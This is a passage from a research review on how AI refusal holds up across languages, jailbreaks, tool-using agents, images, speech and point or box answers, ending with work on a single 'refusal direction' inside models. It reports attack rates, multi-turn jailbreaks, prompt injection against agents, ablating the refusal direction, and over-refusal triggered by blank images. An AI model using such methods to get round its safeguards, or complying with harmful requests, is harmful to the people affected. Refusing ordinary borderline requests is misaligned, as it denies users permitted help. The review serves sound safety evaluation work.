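The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. In both, GPT-4 gave harmful replies to about 13% of the Bengali requests and 3% of the Chinese ones, even though the prompts, translators and judges all differed. But Yong and colleagues class Bengali as medium-resource and Hindi as high-resource, while Deng and colleagues class them as low-resource and medium-resource. These groups are also only a rough guide to how a model will do in a given language. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse in Thai (18.1%) than in Swahili (7.9%), even though Swahili is in a lower-resource group.

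### Incoherent replies

In Hmong, GPT-4 refused only 5% of the requests, but two thirds of its replies were unclear. Some unclear replies in the study repeated phrases or translated the request instead of answering it, and others misread it, for example by taking "script" to mean the script of a play. Among the clear replies, 86% were harmful in Hmong and 76% in Zulu. Sorting all replies into only harmful and harmless would hide this difference and make GPT-4 look safer in Hmong than in Zulu. Counting every reply other than a refusal as harmful would overstate the harm in Hmong, at 95%. Researchers therefore need at least three labels. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusal in English and Somali, uses a judge with three labels and a spot-check by an author who speaks Somali.

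Deng and colleagues also tested Vicuna, an open model with no safety training. It gave harmful replies to 57% of the prompts in English and only 23% in Bengali, where 75% of its replies were incoherent. Llama 2, which had safety training, gave harmful replies to 1.3% of the prompts in Bengali, far below GPT-4's 12.7%. But 41% of Llama 2's Bengali replies were incoherent, so it is unclear how much of the low rate came from refusal.

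### Newer models in chat

Commercial models have improved a good deal since 2023. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages on AdvBench and 200 requests from HarmBench, another public collection. GPT-4o judged the replies in their original language, and native speakers of nine of the ten languages checked a sample. The table gives the share of harmful replies to plain HarmBench requests in six of the languages.

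| Model | English | Chinese | Turkish | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% | 39.5% | 15.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 17.0% | 44.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 12.5% | 28.0% | 33.0% | 38.0% | 49.5% |
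| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 15.0% | 46.5% | 45.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each give harmful answers at about the same rate in every language, and English is one of the two languages in which Claude does worst. The open models still show a wide gap between languages. Every rate is a multiple of half a percent, so the rates must be calculated over all 200 requests, and an incoherent reply therefore lowers the rate just as a refusal does.

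The two Qwen models offer a small test of the prediction that harmful replies first rise and then fall as models become more capable. The larger model was safer than the smaller one in English and Bengali but less safe in Swahili, and the pattern was the same on AdvBench. The smaller model may have understood too little Swahili to give harmful answers, but this is a guess without the rates of incoherent replies.

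AdvBench results can also be compared over time, because Yong and colleagues used the same 520 instructions. In Bengali, GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 13.3% of them in 2023, and GPT-4o to 0.8% two years later. But different judges scored the two tests, and GPT-4o may have been trained on AdvBench, which is public. On HarmBench, GPT-4o's rate of harmful replies was still twice as high in Bengali as in English.

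*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) also found low rates for plain translation. Marx and Dunaiski sent 47 MultiJail prompts to seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek V3 exceeded 10%, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. They conclude that newer safeguards have made translation less effective, but their comparison does not show an improvement. It uses the 83.49% rate that Deng and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili when requests included a jailbreak, a piece of text designed to stop a model from refusing. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate for plain Swahili requests was 7.9%.

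Small open models have improved much less. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three of them, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on AdvBench prompts in 18 languages. They sorted the languages into four tiers by how much training data exists. With plain machine translation, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 8% in the top tier, which includes English, Chinese and Spanish, to more than 70% in the bottom two. It reached 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba.

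These rates probably overstate the harm, because any reply that is not a refusal counts as a success. A filter removes very short replies and those in the wrong language, but a fluent answer that misunderstands the request still counts. Qwen2.5 7B scored 96% in Swahili on this test and 36% on Atil and colleagues' AdvBench test, which counted only harmful content. Different translations and prompts may explain some of that gap, but much of it probably comes from counting useless replies as successes.

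Ifebi and colleagues also report a sharp break between the second tier (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese) and the third (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili). Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and attack type in the second tier and in 31% in the third, but each tier has only 16 combinations, so the drop is from 12 to five. The third tier is also mixed, since plain Hindi requests succeeded against Llama only 15% of the time. Success rates for attacks that altered the script did not follow the tiers. One such attack succeeded against another model, Aya Expanse 8B, on 98% of the prompts in Korean and on none in Yoruba, which is in the lowest tier.

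*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) provides better evidence on small models because it included harmless prompts as a control. The three models it tested refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages they refused 9.8% of harmless prompts, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent, and measurements inside the models suggest that they often detect the harm but don't refuse. The refusal rate for harmful prompts in these languages also varied widely by model, with Gemma 2 9B at 70.3% and Qwen2.5 7B at 28.8%.

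### How jailbreaks change the order of languages

In 2023, the ranking of languages largely disappeared under attack, which suggests that refusal depends on more than how much training text a language has. With a jailbreak in English before each request, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies to 72% of MultiJail's English prompts and to between 79% and 82% of the prompts in each of the three groups of other languages.

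Atil and colleagues found that jailbreaks could reverse the safety ranking of languages. They tried two published jailbreaks, one based on formal logic and one on a specially tuned prompt. On average across the six models, English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe under the logic attack. Telugu was among the least safe for plain requests but the safest under both attacks. The researchers suggest that models interpret unusual prompts better in their stronger languages, and so are easier to manipulate in them.

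The models differed in ways the averages don't show. Under the logic attack, Telugu had a lower harmful rate than English in five of the six models on HarmBench, and the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 6% in both. Under the tuned prompt, Telugu had a lower rate only in the three smallest models. GPT-4o's rate was 15.0% in English and 38.5% in Telugu, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 47.5% in English and 81.5% in Telugu. The small models may have been too weak in Telugu to follow the attack.

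Claude Sonnet 4's results are the hardest to explain by the amount of training data in each language. The tuned prompt never succeeded against it in English, but the harmful rate was 30.5% in German, 45.0% in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. German and Chinese are high-resource languages, so a shortage of text can't explain their rates. Anthropic may have trained the model against such attacks mainly in English, which would leave few safety examples even in languages with plenty of pretraining text, but outsiders can't check this.

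Longer conversations produced a similar reversal. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 conversations in which people had gradually led a model towards harmful content. Across seven models, the attacks succeeded 73% of the time in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. The models also gave more irrelevant or garbled replies in Zulu and Xhosa, so the lower success rates in those languages are poor evidence of better safeguards.

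### Agents instructed in other languages

An agent working in a low-resource language is outside the usual setting of chat safety training in two ways. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, distinguished two points at which such an agent can refuse. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests from HarmBench, each with the address of a web page that would help with the task. A model could refuse immediately, or it could call a tool to fetch the page and then decide what to write. Each request appeared in seven languages, but the page, the system prompt and the tool description stayed in English.

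Models fetched the page for 46.9% of requests in English and an average of 67.4% of requests in other languages, and the rate rose for every model. In the table below, the approximate ASR for each of the four commercial models is its fetch rate multiplied by the share of its answers after fetching that were harmful. This excludes any harmful answers that a model wrote without fetching the page.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Swahili | Igbo | Lao | Haitian Creole |
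|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 18% | 16% | 29% | 62% | 29% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 21% | 21% | 37% | 61% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 45% | 43% | 46% | 62% | 68% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 36% | 33% | 34% | 37% | 49% | 44% |

In Atil and colleagues' chat test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a harmful rate of 6% in both English and Swahili. In a separate study that tested it as an agent, its rate was more than three times as high in Swahili as in English. The studies differ in their selection of requests and their scoring, so the levels are not comparable, but equal results in chat don't guarantee equal results with tools. All four models date from 2025, and there are few comparable results for their successors.

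Several checks support the finding that models fetch more pages for harmful requests in Igbo. Models might simply use tools less selectively in Igbo, so Nawal and colleagues also tested harmless requests to summarise a page. The four commercial models fetched about 95% of these pages in both languages, while fetching for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so the models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo. For the Igbo requests that passed the strictest translation check, the average increase across all ten models was still 23.3 percentage points, compared with 27.5 for the full set. This part of the result also doesn't depend on a judge, because it only measures whether a tool call happened.

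The figures for harmful answers are less certain. Native speakers checked GPT-4o's labels in English, Chinese and Hindi and agreed with 78% to 85% of them, but the labels in the other languages were checked only by comparing automatic judges and translations. Fetching a page is also less serious than sending a phishing email, and some models may do it to find out what the user wants. Gemini fetched every page in Lao and Haitian Creole, so it seems to have done so by default rather than by judging each request. The harmless control did not cover those two languages, so it can't confirm this.

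The small open models, by contrast, fetched more pages in the other languages than in English, but their answers were less often harmful. Nawal and colleagues examined harmless answers from four of these models when they had to write in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were real refusals, while 51.5% either cited difficulty with the language or were unusable.

A product built for local users might do worse than these results suggest. Translating the system prompt and tool descriptions as well raised the commercial models' fetch rate by another 5.8 to 12.1 points, depending on the language.

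Language gaps are smaller when the agent works in widely spoken languages. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models 21 ordinary office tools and 108 unethical workplace requests, such as hiding female applicants from a recruiter. They wrote the requests in Portuguese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. With a system prompt telling them to refuse unethical requests, 14 models took more harmful actions in Hindi than in English, four took fewer and 12 showed no difference. The result for Portuguese was almost the same, but Spanish and Mandarin showed no reliable gap. Llama 3.1 8B was an extreme case, with a harmful rate of 1.2% in English and 40.2% in Hindi.

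The order of the languages changed with the system prompt. With a neutral prompt, Spanish was worse than English for 22 of the 30 models, and the difference for Portuguese was no longer statistically reliable. The overall rate of harmful actions also changed, as it did in the English-only tests of agents, from 2.8% with the ethical prompt to 13.6% with the neutral one.

### The joint exercise by national AI safety institutes

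Government bodies have also tested agents in several languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. The latest it found was in July 2025 and involved institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and North America. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the results of that exercise in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. The tasks included 32 adapted from AgentHarm and 18 from BrowserART, and people labelled the results.

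The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. The larger model behaved safely most often in English, but the smaller one did so more often in French (35%) than in English (24%). Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages.

One reason may be that the pass rate partly measures skill. An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing it outright, but it failed a harmless task if it refused or, in many cases, if it could not get the tools to work. In English, agents could not get the tools to work in about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each model also ran only once per language, and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

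In the Canadian team's tests, both models did worse on fraud in Farsi than in English, by 17 and 15 points. But both were better in Farsi at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in material the agent read for a harmless user. Many more tool calls failed in Farsi, and the agents often finished only part of a harmful task that they completed in English. The team concluded that the agents were less able to follow the attacker's instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. Mismatched generalization predicts the same change for chat models.

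### Translation, judges and local harms

A poor translation can create or hide a gap between languages. In MultiJail, however, human and machine translations gave similar results. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average harmful rate was 10.2% with human translations and 11.2% with machine ones.

Marx and Dunaiski reach the opposite conclusion and call translation quality the critical factor. When native speakers corrected the opening prompt and carried on the conversation themselves, the success rate rose by 12.7 points in Zulu and 12.3 in Xhosa. But it also rose by 15.3 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. Unlike the automatic test, the speakers could adapt to each reply, and they talked to only three of the seven models. Any of these differences could have produced the increase.

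With agents, testers must also decide what to translate. *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual version of existing agent benchmarks, translates only the task and the expected answer. The institutes also translated parts of the tools, which is closer to some real software. But sometimes a name changed in the task and not in the tool, which made the tool fail.

Automatic judges are less reliable in some languages than in others. In the institutes' earlier chat exercise (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*), the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. Often the judge accepted a harmful reply because it opened with a warning. The two models' results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of their English results, so judge errors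 of this size could account for the entire gap between a language and English. For agents the disagreement was higher, between 15% and 41% depending on the judge and language. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than human annotators.

Refusals also vary in form by language. Vij and colleagues report that models avoided a direct no in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it can seem impolite. A detector that looks for translations of English refusal phrases would miss many of these refusals and overstate the harm.

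Even an accurate translation can change whether a request is harmful. The chat exercise included a request about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators of the Cantonese version judged it from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016, so a helpful answer was no longer a violation. Other prompts asked for private details about people with Japanese names or mentioned figures from Japanese media, and the information a model can provide about such people differs between languages. A lower score in one language may therefore reflect the legal or cultural setting of the prompts as well as how often the model refuses.

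Most of these tests start from a list of harms in English, so they can show whether a model still refuses those harms in other languages, but they cannot reveal harms that have no English original. Starting in another language helps. Bonás and colleagues started in Portuguese, but that made the English version the translation, and no bilingual reviewers checked it systematically. Kenya's institute contributed ten fraud tasks to the agent exercise, some involving the mobile payment service M-Pesa. For the Hindi version, the translators replaced M-Pesa with an Indian service, Airtel Money. The new task made more sense to a Hindi speaker, but it no longer tested the same fraud.

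## Harmful requests with images and speech

A translated request still reaches the model as text, but pictures and recorded speech are processed differently. A typical vision language model joins a language model to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into numerical features. A smaller network, the projector, converts those features into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the text together. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* that the language model has had safety training but the projector has not, so the features of a harmful picture can get past safeguards that work for text. Some newer models learn from text and images together instead of having vision added later.

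A picture can form part of a harmful request in three ways. The user may type the request and attach a picture. The picture may contain the request as written words, while the typed text is harmless. Or the picture may show a harmful scene without any harmful words in the picture or the text, as when someone asks how to carry out the activity in a photograph and the activity is a crime. If refusal training mainly teaches a model to react to words, it should carry over best to typed requests, fairly well to words that the model can read in a picture, and worst to harmful scenes.

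### Typed requests, written words and harmful scenes

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all of these on ten open VLMs. They paired each of 472 harmful requests from public collections with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, a safe photo, a harmful scene, and the request written out in an image in three different styles. The typed text was either the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a fixed instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. GPT-4o judged whether the model refused.

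The table gives refusal rates. In the third and fourth numeric columns, the typed text was the fixed instruction, so any harmful content was in the image.

| Model | Typed request, no image | Typed request, harmful scene | Request written in the image | Harmful scene only | Harmless question, harmful scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% | 41.6% |
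| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 95.1% | 89.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 97.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% | 17.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 89.2% | 57.8% | 5.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.4% | 87.1% | 55.4% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 17.4% |
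| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 61.7% | 10.4% | 3.5% |

Adding a picture to a typed harmful request mostly did not reduce refusals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was an exception. It refused 90.7% of requests without a picture, 90.9% with a safe photo and 76.9% with a harmful scene, so the drop came from the picture's content. In about half of the cases where the harmful scene turned a refusal into compliance, the model mentioned the image before complying. GLM-4.1V's refusal rate also fell, by 11 points.

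Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate instead rose from 85.6% to 95.6% with either a blank image or a harmful scene, and to 99.3% with a safe photo. Harm in the picture can't explain the rise, since the safe photo had the largest effect. Most of the other models' refusal rates had little room to rise, because the team had chosen requests that models usually refuse in text.

When only the image carried the harm, every model refused more often if the request was written out in the image (about 88% on average) than if the image showed a scene (about 65%). Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can read in the image. Part of the gap may simply be because a scene is often more ambiguous than a sentence. Four models refused at least 88% of the harmful scenes, so at least some VLMs can recognise visual harm. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the scenes, but its thinking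 version, which writes out its reasoning first, refused only 50.8%.

When a harmful picture came with a harmless question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that harmful images alone rarely trigger refusal. But the questions were unrelated to the pictures, so answering was usually right, and the team labels these refusals over-refusal. The instruction to list the steps is a better test, because a helpful answer to it would explain the harmful activity.

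### Which neurons produce the refusals

Li and colleagues also searched each model for individual neurons that cause refusal. They first picked neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then replaced each candidate's activity with its average on harmless requests, and kept the neuron if this made refusal less likely. Other neurons can take over when one stops working, so the team ran the search three times, switching off the neurons it had already found before each repeat.

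The search found 48 to 130 neurons per model for typed requests, about 0.01% of the total. It found zero to nine for harmful scenes, although that search covered more parts of the network.

Switching off the text neurons reduced refusal of typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusal of pictures of harmful scenes paired with harmless typed instructions by 20 points. Some of the refusal learned from text therefore seems to carry over to pictures through the same neurons. Switching off the visual neurons had no consistent effect.

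A model with few visual neurons can still have safeguards against harmful pictures. The search found no visual neurons in Gemma-4-31B, yet the model refused more than 90% of the harmful scenes used in the search. Its visual safeguards may be spread over many neurons that each contribute little. More than four fifths of the harmful scenes came from a single collection, which may also have limited what the search could find.

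### Blank images and borderline requests

Larger commercial models show a rise in refusals similar to Qwen3-VL-2B's. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank white image to every request and left the text unchanged. They used 100 neutral instructions, 100 borderline requests (harmless questions that sound harmful, for example about privacy or self-harm) and 100 openly harmful requests. Each cell in the table gives the rate without the image and then with it.

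| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | ASR, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

For three of the four models, the blank image raised over-refusal on the borderline requests by 23 to 51 points. The first sample covered only deception and harassment, and a second sample of 30 requests from each of ten categories showed that the first had understated the effect. The benefit was smaller. Claude's ASR fell by 18 points, but the other models' fell by six points or less, and GPT-4o mini's drop could be due to chance.

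Refusing more often when an image is attached might be justified if people attach images more often to risky requests than to safe ones. Zhang and colleagues can't measure whether they do, but argue that a model following this rule should respond the same way to any image that contains no information. These models did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black image than with a white one, and Qwen3-VL-8B's was 16 points higher with a large blank image than with a small one. Longer input doesn't explain this, because adding an equivalent amount of filler text did not raise Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate. Telling the three affected commercial models to ignore the image reduced the increase in refusals by only 6 to 12 points.

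Not all VLMs behave this way. The blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on borderline requests by 28 to 32 points in three separate runs. The model had no company filter around it, so the effect can come from the model itself. Three other open models showed no reliable change on these requests, and in one open family only the newest of three generations showed the effect. The blank image made Pixtral 12B less safe, raising its ASR on harmful requests from 48% to 81%.

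### Why a model can be stricter and still miss visual harm

A model may become more likely to refuse when a request includes an image without getting better at recognising what the image shows. Suppose it refuses when its estimate of harm passes a cut-off, and any attached image raises that estimate by a fixed amount. Neutral requests stay well below the cut-off, and openly harmful ones were already above it. Borderline requests start just below it, so many of them are now refused. If the image's content adds little to the estimate, the model may still fail to refuse a harmless sentence paired with a harmful picture.

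Qwen3-VL-2B fits this description. Adding any image made it refuse more typed harmful requests, but when asked to list the steps of a harmful activity shown in a picture, it still complied 44% of the time. Neither study tested the explanation directly, and the explanation doesn't account for Pixtral 12B. It does show why a test that only attaches images to harmful text can make a model look safer with pictures than it is.

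### When the answer is a point or a box

The studies discussed so far changed the model's input. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) kept the image and question the same and changed the form of the answer. The model either replied in text or marked a location on the image with a point or a box, a task called visual grounding. A box gives less information than a paragraph of instructions, but a robot or a computer-control program may act on it without a person checking it first.

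Their 15,401 matched pairs come from three collections. The 659 pairs about direct harm each combine a harmless photo and a question into a harmful request. Another 164 ask a robot to do something that would hurt a person or damage property or the robot itself. The remaining 14,578, or 95% of the total, ask which person in a photo fits a stereotype. Saying that the picture gives no evidence either way counts as a refusal there. The table gives the refusal rates for each form of answer.

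| Model | Direct harm, text | Direct harm, location | Robot safety, text | Robot safety, location | Stereotypes, text | Stereotypes, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6% | 74.1% | 86.0% | 39.6% | 88.9% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.8% | 7.7% | 27.4% | 3.7% | 73.4% | 5.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 45.3% | 1.6% | 39.6% | 12.2% | 42.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.0% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 4.9% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
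| VisionReasoner-7B | 41.0% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 3.0% | 86.1% | 0.6% |

Every model refused less often in every collection when it had to give a location. Refusal rates fell by an average of 44 points for direct harm, 59 for stereotypes and 31 for robot safety. The robot-safety drop was smaller partly because most models already refused few of those requests in text.

The scoring probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. An empty answer or a box around an irrelevant object counts as a refusal, so a model that is bad at finding objects looks safer. The use of Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge is more of a concern, because it was also one of the tested models and had rewritten many of the source items as harmful requests. But the gaps are large in all five models, so judging errors are unlikely to be the main cause.

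Models asked for coordinates have no obvious way to refuse, so the team tried two system prompts on the four models that accept system prompts. One told the model to refuse dangerous or unethical requests, and the other also let it refuse by giving dummy coordinates. The first raised Claude's rate of refusing to locate people by stereotype from 40.9% to 66.8%, and Gemini's from 5.3% to 36.2%. VisionReasoner's refusal rate stayed below 5% on all three collections with either prompt. Allowing dummy coordinates did not consistently help, and it made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse 43.7% of a set of harmless questions in text, up from none. With either prompt, every model still refused less often when asked for locations than when answering in text.

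VisionReasoner also shows the mismatch between words and actions that Cartagena and Teixeira found in tool-using agents. It writes out its reasoning before answering. On the stereotype questions, that reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, but the model still marked somebody in more than 99% of its answers.

### What fine-tuning changed

Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on a few thousand examples. Only 120 to 300 of these were refusals, mostly of requests for a location. The rest were ordinary location tasks and harmless requests that the model should answer. The table shows the versions that learned to refuse in plain text.

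| Measure | Qwen3-VL-8B, before | Qwen3-VL-8B, after | VisionReasoner, before | VisionReasoner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm refused, text | 78.0% | 92.9% | 41.0% | 94.8% |
| Direct harm refused, location | 9.7% | 96.5% | 3.9% | 97.4% |
| Stereotypes refused, text | 88.8% | 93.0% | 86.1% | 96.6% |
| Stereotypes refused, location | 15.0% | 92.8% | 0.6% | 95.8% |
| Robot safety refused, text | 45.7% | 79.9% | 20.1% | 89.0% |
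| Robot safety refused, location | 4.9% | 68.9% | 3.0% | 85.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (MOSSBench) | 15.3% | 24.7% | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary locations found correctly | 65.5% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 64.1% |

The robot-safety results are the most informative, because the training data contained no requests of that kind. After training, both models refused to give harmful locations far more often than they had originally refused the same requests in text. Qwen3-VL-8B still did much better when the target was a person (97.2%) than when it was the robot (59.0%) or property (64.0%). But training also increased over-refusal on MOSSBench, a separate set of harmless requests with images.

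Shayegani and colleagues retrained Qwen3-VL-8B with safety data in only one form, either locations or text, to find out which examples mattered. Location data alone raised refusal in both forms, to between 71% and 94% for locations and between 85% and 96% for text, but over-refusal on MOSSBench reached 55.0%. Text data alone left refusal to give locations at 3% or less in all three collections, lower than before any training. They interpret this as mismatched generalization, in which refusals learned in text did not carry over to another kind of output.

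That interpretation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Every mix also contained 1,548 ordinary location tasks. In the text-only mix, no example involving a location was a refusal, so the model may have learned to always give one. The fall below the starting level looks more like an effect of those tasks than a simple failure of text refusals to spread. The text-only mix also had just 20 refusals, compared with 100 in the other, although those 20 were enough to raise refusal in text on two of the three collections.

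### Spoken requests

Some voice assistants transcribe speech first and pass the words to an ordinary language model. Newer speech models process the sound directly, so refusal has to carry over from text to audio. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the largest matched comparison of text and audio in *VoxSafeBench*. They collected 8,708 openly harmful requests in English and Chinese and presented each one as text, as clear synthetic speech, and as synthetic speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the replies.

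Refusal carried over almost completely from text to speech. Among the seven of eight model versions that accepted both, English refusal rates were at most 1.2 percentage points lower in varied speech than in text. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech, at 92.3% compared with 82.5% in text. The largest fall in Chinese was Gemini 3 Flash's, from 89.1% to 84.7%. The test may be easier than real conversation, because the team discarded clips that software transcribed incorrectly. These made up 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, so the results are less informative about speakers whose speech is hard to transcribe automatically.

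Other safeguards carried over less well. When a request contained a password or account number that the model was not supposed to repeat, Gemini 3 Pro repeated it 23.9% of the time in text and 81.2% in varied speech. The open models did slightly better in speech than in text. The harm is debatable, since the user had supplied the secret, but the change in Gemini's behaviour is large.

Speech, like images, can also convey a risk that the words alone do not. Wang and colleagues had a child's voice ask how to use a power drill, for example, and checked whether the model mentioned the child and gave a warning or declined. Qwen3-Omni could tell a child's voice from an adult's 90.0% of the time when asked directly, but took it into account in only 0.5% of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 39.5%, and in 85.0% when the text stated that the speaker was a child. These users meant no harm, so the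 test concerns judgement more than refusal, but it shows that a model can recognise a child's voice and still fail to act on it.

Two other studies found larger differences between typed and spoken requests. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) compared typed requests with synthetic speech in a neutral voice and five emotional ones. Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 1.0% of the typed requests and an average of 5.0% of the spoken ones. For Typhoon-audio, the rates were 56.4% and 79.6%.

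*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real people speaking English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. Across eight models, between 10% and 44% of replies to spoken requests were harmful or controversial, and rates were generally higher than for typed requests. This comparison is less exact than the one in *VoxSafeBench* because the harmful part was spoken and followed by a short typed question, whereas the typed version put everything in one message. Nearly a third of the requests concerned stereotypes, and many replies to these were classed as controversial rather than clearly harmful.

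In the same study, Savoldi and colleagues ran a control that avoids the problem of the split request. They left the harmful request entirely in text and attached a recording of silence or background noise. Most of the open models gave harmful or controversial replies more often than they did without the recording, by up to 20 points for Voxtral. A blank image had the opposite effect on several VLMs, making them stricter.

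## What happens inside the model when refusal fails

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone why a silent recording makes some models less safe while a blank image makes others stricter. A model that complies with a harmful request may have missed the harm, or detected it and complied anyway. In open models, researchers can investigate this by reading the numbers the model computes before it answers and changing them to see whether the answer changes.

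### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. The activation at the last token before the reply matters most here, because the model computes the start of the reply from it, such as an apology or a tool call.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in this space of numbers largely controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

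r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Here μ is the mean activation at one layer and one token position. Every combination of layer and position gives a candidate for r. The team tried the candidates on further instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

Researchers can then score any new prompt by how far its activation x extends along r. The score is s = x · r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. They can also change the score in three ways. Removing the direction sets the score to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Adding the direction moves the activation towards the harmful average. Patching replaces the score with the one from another run, such as a run of the same request in chat.

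Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0), and a prompt with the activation (3, 7) has a score of 3. Removing the direction gives (0, 7), adding r gives (7, 7), and patching in a chat score of 5 gives (5, 7), all without changing the second number.

When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, the models complied with many harmful instructions, although they normally refused nearly all of them. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

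Later work has complicated this result. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although adding any of them had similar effects. Other research that Ifebi and colleagues review found families of directions that can control refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding a refusal direction had a strong effect in Llama, a moderate one in Qwen and a weak one in Gemma.

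### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request in two ways that look the same from outside. If nothing in its activations marks the request as harmful, it needs to learn to recognise that kind of harm. If the activations do mark the request as harmful, it lacks the link from recognition to refusal.

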